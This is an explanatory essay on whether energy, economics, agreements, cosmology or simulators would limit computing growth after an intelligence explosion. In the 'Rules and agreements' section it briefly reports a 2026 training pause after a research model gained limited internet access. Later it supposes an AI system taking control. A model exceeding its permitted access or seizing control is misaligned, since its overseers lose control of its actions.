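In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's total, up from 485 in 2025. Its latest projection for 2030, in November's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, is about 1,000 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026), or growth of about 16% a year from 2025. This projection is from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on the policies governments have announced (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). By comparison, the IEA expects the world's total electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026).

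That is strong growth for an electricity user, but it's too slow for computing to keep growing at its present rate. In the April projection, AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use in five years. If AI computing tripled every year, it would grow 243-fold in that time, so operations per joule would have to rise 81-fold, or 2.4× a year, compared with 1.25 to 1.4× a year recently. With gains of 1.4× a year, computing could grow about 16-fold by 2030 on the IEA's figures.

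The two trends probably can't both continue. The IEA's figure of 50% for 2025 already looks low for a year in which the stock of AI chips tripled, perhaps because many of those chips are in data centres that it doesn't count as AI-focused. The agency says bottlenecks are making faster growth less likely in the near term, though growth could exceed its projections after 2030. So the slowdown it projects comes more from limits on what companies can build than from customers having all the computing they want.

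Money could run short too. Capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to grow by another 75% in 2026. The companies can't pay for all of this themselves, so construction now depends on what outside investors think AI will earn.

### Where demand might stop

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg describes a modest future in which most people become software and live in virtual worlds. If they don't need to keep expanding, solar panels on part of the Sahara could power all of them indefinitely. He had assumed quantum-dot computers, but ordinary chips might be enough. Eight billion uploaded people at 10^16 FLOP/s each would draw 280 gigawatts on chips at the CMOS limit. At 33 watts per square metre, the panels would cover about 8,500 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of the Sahara. If each person needed 10^18 FLOP/s,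 the panels would cover about 9% of the Sahara.

Sandberg thinks this future is slightly unlikely to last, because sooner or later somebody would want to explore space. A civilisation can be satisfied on average and still contain a few people who want much more, which is the same difficulty that competition creates.

Diminishing returns are a different reason to stop. Some tasks have an exact answer, and a company that has worked out its payroll correctly gains nothing by working it out again. For other tasks, more computing always helps, but by less and less. Suppose each doubling of computing, C, adds the same amount of value, and each unit of computing costs p. The user wants to maximise

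v × ln C − p × C

where v measures how much the task matters. The best choice is C = v/p, so the user spends exactly v whatever the price. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the user buys ten times as much of it. If energy per operation has also fallen tenfold, electricity use stays the same.

So even with quite steep diminishing returns, the number of operations keeps rising, although spending doesn't. Total operations would level off while computing keeps getting cheaper only if returns fell faster than this on nearly every task people care about and nobody could find new tasks. That could happen eventually, but it isn't true of AI in 2026.

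### Rules and agreements

A civilisation could also decide that growing more slowly is safer. In 2026 AI companies began to hold back some of their training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

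These delays matter more as precedents than for the computing they prevented. A company that postpones a training run can use the same chips for something else, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. Even if every chip factory in the world had closed for six weeks and production had then grown as before, the stock of computing on any later date would be only about 12% smaller than without the closure.

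An agreement that changed the growth rate would matter much more. It would have to limit chips or electricity, last for years, and cover nearly everyone, since a group outside it with 1% of the computers can take the lead in little more than a decade. Large data centres are hard to hide, which would make violations easier to detect. According to the forum post about Sandberg's talk, a civilisation has to agree on such rules before it spreads out, because its distant parts will eventually lose contact with each other.

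### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose a much stranger reason for restraint. The physicist Enrico Fermi famously asked why, if intelligent aliens are common, we don't see any. Their answer, the aestivation hypothesis, is that the aliens have already spread widely and are now waiting. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer, as some animals do.)

The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which falls with temperature. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 K, and it cools as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of 2.7×10^-30 K, set by the universe's accelerating expansion. A joule saved until then could erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. On this reasoning, converting the mass of the Earth into energy then would support about a hundred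 times more computing than converting the whole observable universe now.

The practical gain is much smaller, as Sandberg and colleagues show for a civilisation that owns a supercluster of galaxies. Computing produces heat, so the civilisation can get close to the temperature of space only by computing very slowly. The table uses Sandberg and colleagues' temperatures and an energy supply of about 2×10^62 joules. The first row gives the amount of computing the civilisation could do at today's temperature.

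| Working temperature | Power | Bits erased in total | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | – | 7×10^84 | – |
| 7.6×10^-6 K | 5.7×10^21 W | 2×10^90 | about 400,000 |
| 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 2×10^93 | about 300 million |
| about 10^-30 K | about 10^-75 W | 10^115 | about 10^30 |

They give 10^80 for the second row, but their energy and temperature make it about 10^90. In the last row, the civilisation would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after erasing each bit for the heat to escape. They consider 10^-8 K more realistic, but running at that temperature would take 5.7×10^44 years, and matter may not last that long. If protons decay after about 10^33 years, the civilisation can do no better than the second row's gain of 400,000, which is still enormous but far below 10^30.

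Waiting also has to be safe. Waiting 1.4 trillion years for a reward 10^30 times larger is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing everything stays below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation would have removed most dangers, could keep backups, and could pause its minds so that nobody experienced the wait. They also assume that it has solved its coordination problems, because one impatient group could wake up early and use up the saved resources.

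Astronomical observations are also a problem for the hypothesis. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing it, admits that even a sleeping civilisation should have machines collecting gas and stopping stars from drifting out of galaxies. Astronomers have seen no sign of this.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that the physics behind the hypothesis is wrong. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else. The hypothesis assumes that the entropy must go into the background radiation, where the energy required depends on how cold space is. But it could go into any matter that isn't yet in equilibrium, and the universe is full of such matter.

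Take two blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, that each need 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An ideal heat engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the colder block. This can continue until both blocks reach 250 K. By then their total entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 446 joules per kelvin

which is room for about 5×10^25 erased bits. The temperature of space appears nowhere in the calculation, so the owner gets the same number of bits now or in a trillion years. What gets used up is negentropy, the gap between a system's actual entropy and the most it could have, and one bit of negentropy always erases one bit.

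Bennett and colleagues accept that a civilisation would gain from waiting once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it to a single temperature. If that temperature was 300 K, an ideal engine running between the matter and space at 3 K would let the civilisation erase about 94 units' worth of bits. Waiting until space had cooled to 0.03 K would raise that to about 9,990. Even then, it might do better to enclose some of the background radiation in boxes and use it as another reservoir. They add that the incentive to wait might disappear altogether in a more realistic model of the expanding universe.

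The reply succeeds against the main claim, because a civilisation can do a vast amount of computing today without reducing what it can do later. Its weak point is that this holds only if the entropy stays in matter the civilisation controls. A swarm of computers around a star would radiate its heat into space, which would reduce later computing somewhat. But the star would radiate that energy anyway. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over its lifetime, and they don't expect waiting civilisations to bother putting stars out. A civilisation that computed with starlight would therefore lose almost no later computing.

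A civilisation would still have a good reason to compute slowly. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that the negentropy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to the time allowed for it. But a civilisation that wants to compute slowly should start as soon as possible, and it would need to stay active anyway to defend itself. A forum discussion, *In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*, adds that the civilisation may need the results of its computing early to influence what happens to the universe later.

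### Waiting in the first decades

None of this could affect the decades after an intelligence explosion. Space cools so slowly that waiting a century would increase the number of bits a joule could erase by less than one part in 100 million. Present computers are also far too hot and inefficient for the temperature of space to matter.

Waiting for better chips is a more realistic temptation. Suppose a computation would take D years on today's machines and new machines get 1.4 times faster each year. Someone who waits w years before buying a machine finishes after

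w + D / 1.4^w years

Waiting for better chips would finish a computation sooner only if it would take more than about three years on today's chips. If AI made chips improve by 2.9× a year, that threshold would fall to about 11 months. The longest training run that Epoch AI considers takes nine months, so even then a company in a hurry would start at once.

A company that cared more about cost than time might still wait, since the same money would buy more computing next year. But its rivals would then have a year's lead and the customers it could have served. During those decades, how much computing people chose to use would depend mainly on how much it earned, how hard companies and countries were competing, and whether governments agreed to limit it.

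## Whether a simulated civilisation would become too expensive to run

Some philosophers have suggested that if our world is a computer simulation, its owners could limit how much computing we do, regardless of our own power supply or preferences. All our computing would ultimately run on their machines, and they might switch us off if an intelligence explosion made us use far more.

### The simulation argument

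In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known reason to take this idea seriously. He imagines a "posthuman" civilisation, which has most of the technology that the laws of physics allow. It might run ancestor simulations, which recreate its own past in enough detail that the simulated people are conscious. Bostrom assumes that a program would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail. Many philosophers, but not all, accept this assumption.

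Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each posthuman civilisation runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

f × N / (f × N + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand became posthuman and each of those ran a million simulations, f × N would be 1,000, and 99.9% of such people would live in simulations. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost none of those that do run many ancestor simulations, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The argument doesn't show which. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris cites Bostrom as having put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20%. In *The Simulation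 Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) calls the probability substantial but says he tends not to give a number.

N could be very large because simulating human minds would take little of a posthuman civilisation's computing power. Bostrom estimates the operations needed to simulate everyone who has ever lived by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He gives the total as 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but his figures actually multiply to between 1.5×10^34 and 1.5×10^37. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because he cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second. At 10^16 operations per second for each brain, that computer could simulate all of human mental history in under two millionths of a second.

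This total leaves out any computers that the simulated people build. Bostrom says in an aside that simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power. If so, he says, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman.

### The argument for a shutdown

Bostrom doesn't develop this remark, but it depends on five premises:

1. We live in a simulation.
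2. Computing done inside the simulation costs the simulators computing of their own.
3. An intelligence explosion would greatly increase the number of operations that machines in our world perform.
4. The simulators couldn't afford this increase, or wouldn't want to pay for it.
5. They would respond by stopping the simulation, instead of slowing it down, simplifying it or limiting our computers.

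Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, are the most confident that something like this would happen. They list ten reasons why a simulation might end and consider overloaded computers the most probable, because they think it follows inevitably from the simulation argument. They expect a shutdown soon after AI with general intelligence appears, since a superintelligent AI would probably run simulations in which further AIs emerged and ran their own. They expect most of the kinds of simulation they consider likely to end within tens to hundreds of years. They ranked the reasons by judgement rather than calculation, and "inevitably" is too strong, because the simulation argument doesn't establish any of the five premises.

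An intelligence explosion might not make machines perform many more operations. If it came from better software on the same chips, the simulators would need almost no extra computing power.

Uploading might not require much more computing either. The simulators are already computing eight billion brains. If all those people moved into computers inside the simulation, ran at ordinary speed and needed the same number of operations as before, the total would stay about the same. It might even fall a little, because the simulators would no longer have to simulate people's bodies. The total would rise only if people made copies of themselves, ran faster, or used less efficient programs than the simulators do.

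### Whether our computers add to the cost at all

If the simulators calculate what every atom is doing, always at the same level of detail, a kilogram of silicon takes the same amount of computing to simulate whether it is sand on a beach or a chip running at full speed. Turchin and colleagues say that simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than 10^80 FLOP/s. That total would already include the atoms in the inhabitants' computers, even if a civilisation used the Sun's whole output for computing, so no amount of computing by the inhabitants would increase it.

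The simulators might also take a mixed approach, computing the Earth in full detail but the rest of the universe only roughly. They would then need more computing power when people built things in space, and simulating a hotel there would take as much as simulating a data centre of the same mass.

Bostrom expects simulators to save computing by leaving out most details. They could ignore the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in a highly compressed form. If somebody was about to look through an electron microscope, the simulators could fill in plausible detail. He compares this with video games, which draw only what a player can see. Simplified simulations need so much less computing that the same computers could run vastly more of them, so most simulated people would live in a simplified one. If we live in a simulation, ours probably leaves out detail,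 and our computers probably add to the computing it needs.

Computers are an exception to this kind of saving because people can check their results, which depend on microscopic events that nobody watches. Bostrom suggests that simulators might have to represent computers down to their individual logic elements. He thought that simulating the computers of 2003 in this detail would be no problem, but says in a footnote that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing than simulating our brains.

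Bitcoin's computing would be hard for simulators to fake. The machines that maintain this digital currency compete to find a number that gives a rare kind of result when put through a standard formula. Anyone can check a winning number almost instantly, but the only known way to find one is to try a huge number of candidates. Simulators could skip the failed attempts made in our world, but without a shortcut they would need about as many of their own to find a winner. Turchin and colleagues put the network's computing in 2019 at about 10^23 FLOP/s, which is close to the combined peak of the world's AI chips in mid-2026. The figure is only a rough equivalent because Bitcoin machines don't do floating-point arithmetic.

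The simulators could shorten other computing much more easily. If a million people stream the same film, the simulators need to decode it only once. They could also write a chatbot's answers with a program that needs less computing, and people would notice only if they could rerun the original model under identical conditions and compare the results. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI software could become about 10^13 times more efficient. Simulators who already had such software might reproduce the useful work of our AIs with a tiny fraction of the operations our chips perform.

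On the other hand, simulating every transistor in an H100 through every clock cycle would take about 1.5×10^20 operations a second. The chip itself performs 2×10^15, so simulators would need about 70,000 operations for each one of ours. They would have no reason to do this unless somebody was examining the circuits, since reproducing the results of the arithmetic would be enough.

Quantum computers could be a bigger problem for the simulators. Fully describing 300 quantum bits can take 2^300 numbers, about 2×10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the simulators had only ordinary computers, simulating one good quantum computer might take more computing than simulating all our AI chips, unless they could find its answers in some other way. Bostrom points out that they could use quantum computers themselves.

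### How much our computers would cost

This rough comparison assumes that the simulators need one operation for each operation in our world. Eight billion brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each take 8×10^25 FLOP/s. The last column shows how long the machines would take to perform 1.5×10^36 operations, the total for all human mental history at the same rate per brain.

| Computing inside the simulation | FLOP/s | Compared with eight billion brains | Time to match human mental history |
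|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the AI chips of 2024 | 10^22 | 1/8,000 | 5 million years |
| AI chips in mid-2026, at their peak | 9×10^22 | 1/900 | 500,000 years |
| All present human power use, at 10^12 FLOP per joule | 2×10^25 | 1/4 | 2,400 years |
| The same power, at the estimated CMOS limit | 6×10^27 | 70 times | 8 years |
| 10^16 watts, at the CMOS limit | 3×10^30 | 36,000 times | 6 days |
| The Sun's whole output, at 10^12 FLOP per joule | 3.8×10^38 | 5 trillion times | 4 milliseconds |

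Simulating machines that perform 10^22 FLOP/s adds only one part in 8,000 to the computing needed to simulate the brains. Even if humanity used all its power to run present-day chips, the total would rise by only a quarter. But simulating a single second of computing powered by the whole Sun would take more operations than Bostrom's total for simulating human history, even if each brain needs 10^17 operations per second, the top of his range.

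The first three rows depend heavily on how the simulators work. If they simulated every transistor, machines performing 10^22 FLOP/s would take nine times as much computing to simulate as the brains. If they could simulate a brain with only 10^14 FLOP/s, the AI chips of mid-2026 would already add about a ninth to the total. But no plausible change to these assumptions would make the computing needed to simulate a civilisation powered by the Sun small compared with that needed for eight billion people.

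The simulators would have little reason to stop when AI began to improve itself. If the stock of AI chips kept tripling every year, then a little over six years after mid-2026, simulating our machines would take as much computing as simulating our brains. After about 12 years, the machines would have performed as many operations as all human brains in history. If computing grew sixfold a year instead, simulating the machines would take as much computing as simulating our brains in under four years.

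Whether simulating a civilisation would take too much computing depends on how much the simulators have. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could simulate a Sun-powered civilisation with present-day chips in real time, using less than a thousandth of its capacity. But that civilisation would presumably improve its chips. If they approached the ceiling based on Landauer's limit, the civilisation could perform about 10^46 FLOP/s, and simulating it would take 10,000 such computers. If a simulated civilisation became as large and advanced as the one simulating it, and the simulators could find no shortcuts, simulating it would take all the computing they had.

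Simulators might also stop long before they ran out of computing power, because they had better uses for it. Simulating one year of a Sun-powered civilisation with present-day chips would take as many operations as simulating all of human history eight billion times. Someone who wanted to compare many histories could run far more of them by stopping each one before this stage.

### Our own simulations as the trigger

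The philosopher Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, thinks the greatest danger would come from running ancestor simulations of our own. The simulators would have to support these too, along with any simulations that the people in them ran. IEET's *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near* makes a similar point, that the cost of each simulation passes up to every level above it. (IEET is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.)

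Greene compares this with trying to use your computer to simulate yourself using your computer. The simulated computer would have to contain another simulation, and so on, so the program would never finish. Programmers today usually terminate programs that loop forever or use up the machine's resources, and simulators might do the same. Greene accepts that simulating other advanced technology would also take more computing, but argues that the increase would be limited and predictable, while nested simulations would need ever more computing without limit.

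Nested simulations, however, can't use more computing than the machine they run on provides. If a computer in our world performs 10^25 FLOP/s, simulating it takes about 10^25 FLOP/s, whether it is proving theorems or running thousands of ancestor simulations. Adding more levels divides the same operations among more people, so each level must run more slowly or contain less. The computing the simulators needed would therefore depend much more on how many computers we built than on what we ran on them. Ancestor simulations might still require more of it than other programs if their results were harder to compute in fewer operations, or if people built many more computers to run them.

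Greene also has an argument about evidence, which doesn't depend on unlimited growth. In the example, a computer scientist called Margaret has written a program to simulate her past life millions of times, with small variations. To prevent endless nesting, the program stops any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Margaret has to decide whether to run the program, knowing that she will learn a lot if she is the original but will die if she is one of the simulated ones.

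Suppose running the program is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she isn't, while not running it is worth 0 in either case. If p is the probability that she is in a simulation, given that she decides to run it, the expected value of running it is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

The original Margaret has the same reasons as the simulated ones, so if this Margaret decides to run the program, the original probably did too. In that case there are millions of simulated Margarets and one original, so p is almost 1 and the expected value is almost −1. She therefore shouldn't run it.

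This calculation uses evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the value of the outcomes it is evidence for. Causal decision theory, which considers only what the action would cause, gives a less stable answer. The more confident Margaret is that she will run the program, the more confident she should be that running it would kill her. But if she is sure she won't run it, she has less reason to think she is in a simulation, and running it seems safe. Greene still thinks running it would be irrational. If she expects to refuse for reasons the original Margaret would share, she can conclude that she probably isn't in a simulation.

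We don't know whether our simulators, if we have any, follow a rule like Margaret's. Greene replies that even a small risk would matter. If physicists had found a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a giant implosion, they would have needed an extreme reward to justify running it. Civilisations that reasoned this way would not run ancestor simulations, which gives us a reason to doubt that we are in one.

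Turchin and colleagues object that some civilisations would take the risk, and that aliens who simulated us might not reason as we do. If only one civilisation in a million ignored the danger, but each of these ran a trillion simulations, nearly everyone with experiences like ours would still live in a simulation.

### What the simulators could do instead

Simulators who found us too expensive could run the simulation more slowly, and we wouldn't notice because our clocks would slow down too. But if they had only enough hardware to run eight billion brains in real time, simulating one second of a Sun-powered civilisation would take 150,000 years. Slowing down also wouldn't reduce the number of operations, so they would save nothing if they paid for each one. It would work best for patient simulators with reversible computers, which use less energy per operation when they run slowly.

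In his FAQ, Bostrom suggests that the simulators might also prevent a civilisation from using excessive computing, or end that civilisation soon after it began to do so. If they prevented it, we might find that chips stopped improving for reasons that looked natural. If they ended the civilisation, he adds, they wouldn't necessarily end the lives of the people in it. Either way, most simulated civilisations would never run genuine simulations of their own.

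Greene doubts that researchers would interfere, because it could ruin their results. They would learn little from an experiment on how people behave if they had changed the laws of physics so that some computers failed, or altered people's minds so that nobody wanted to build computers. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, historians might run many simulations with slightly different starting conditions and look for patterns. It would be simpler to stop a simulation and start another than to keep adjusting it.

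Historians who wanted to know what caused the First World War would have no reason to keep their simulation running until 2026. If we live in a research simulation, either the researchers are studying our time or a later period, or it has so far cost too little for anyone to bother stopping it.

Simulators might also move people to a simulation that needs less computing. Turchin and colleagues suggest an afterlife that runs slowly, where minds might eventually merge and reduce the computing needed. Greene replies that we can't predict what simulators would consider right, so we shouldn't count on them to do this.

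Nobody inside a simulation can know how much computing the simulators have, which is a more basic problem for all the estimates of computing load. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge this, though they still think overload is the most probable cause of a shutdown. Bostrom notes that physics in the simulators' universe might allow much more powerful computers than ours does. If the simulators had 10^60 FLOP/s, even a Sun-powered civilisation near the Landauer-based ceiling would use about one part in 10^14 of it. They might still prefer to use that small share for shorter histories, but only if they wanted more of those than they could already run.

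We can infer little about the simulators' computing budget from our survival so far. Computing has grown enormously since the 1940s and nobody has switched us off, but people whose simulations had stopped wouldn't be here to notice. Turchin and colleagues make the same point about the some 20 years in which people have discussed simulations without any obvious consequences.

### If they want to see the explosion

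An intelligence explosion could be what the simulators want to observe. Turchin and colleagues think a superintelligent AI might run "singularity simulations", varying the starting conditions to learn what kinds of AI other civilisations are likely to create. The forum post *Our Reality* suggests that we live in one. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) describes how scientists might simulate many versions of the 21st century to see how often nuclear war broke out, or test superintelligent systems in simulated worlds before deciding whether to release them.

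Researchers like these would have to keep paying for at least part of the explosion. Turchin and colleagues point out that the researchers would miss the most interesting results if the simulation ended before AI started improving itself, but that the cost would become enormous if it continued for long afterwards.

The early years might need little extra computing, though. If humanity devoted all its power to AI on present-day chips, the simulation would need only a quarter more computing than the brains alone. Simulators who wanted to know which AI system took control, or whether anybody survived, could probably find out before the machines needed thousands of times as much computing as the brains. They might then stop because they had their answer, around the time the computing demand would have become a problem anyway. Turchin and colleagues could therefore be right that a shutdown would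 follow soon after strong AI, even if the simulators had enough computing to continue.

### What this would mean for us

An early shutdown would not make it less likely that we live in a simulation. Bostrom's formula compares people who live before their civilisation becomes posthuman, and a simulation that stopped at that point would still contain all of them. It would also use less computing, so the simulators could run more simulations, which would, if anything, raise the fraction of people like us who live in one.

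Ćirković (2015), in *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk*, gives a different reason to think that AI, on balance, makes it less likely that we live in a simulation in a range of plausible scenarios. He finds a general link between the simulation argument and the AI technologies that would make simulations possible, along with the existential risks those technologies bring. He thinks we should therefore give higher priority to "traditional" risks such as misused biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes.

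Saad describes one way such a link could work. Civilisations may learn to create intelligent simulated beings at about the same time as they develop AI that could destroy them. If AI usually destroyed them first, few would run ancestor simulations, and f × N in Bostrom's formula would be smaller. But f × N would have to be very small to change the conclusion, because the few survivors could run so many simulations.

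In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) argues that most simulations must stop before their civilisations grow very large, because simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take at least a planet-sized computer. In those simulations, trying to influence the distant future would achieve nothing, but helping people today would still do good. Tomasik uses this to challenge the belief, held by some people who want to do good, that nearly all the value of our actions lies in how they affect the next few billion years.

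He turns this into a calculation. Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N now the much larger amount that an average advanced civilisation eventually creates. F is the fraction of that larger amount that goes into simulating planets at our stage. With some simplifying assumptions, the probability that we live in the original world is

E / (E + N × F)

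If we do, our actions could affect N/E times as much experience in the distant future as they could now. Tomasik multiplies this by T, for how much more intense and controllable future experiences might be, and by D, for how much harder it is to influence them. After allowing for the chance that we live in a simulation, the value of helping the distant future compared with helping now is

T × D / (E/N + F)

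He gets the same ratio if he assumes all our copies, simulated and original, act together. His figures are 10^4 for T, 10^-3 for D and 10^-6 for F, and he suggests that E/N might be below 10^-30. If nobody ever simulated planets like ours, F would be zero and helping the distant future would be about 10^31 times as valuable as helping now. With his value of F, it is only 10^7 times as valuable.

That is still an overwhelming advantage, as Tomasik says, but it depends on guesses. He thinks F could be close to 1, which would reduce the ratio to 10, or below 10^-15, which would raise it above 10^16. He also assumes that no simulation has a long future, which is uncertain because nobody knows how much computing simulators would have. But his argument doesn't require them to run out of computing. Even if they let a few simulated civilisations grow for billions of years, the computing used for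 each one could instead run an enormous number of short histories, and nearly all the simulated people at our stage could still be living in those.
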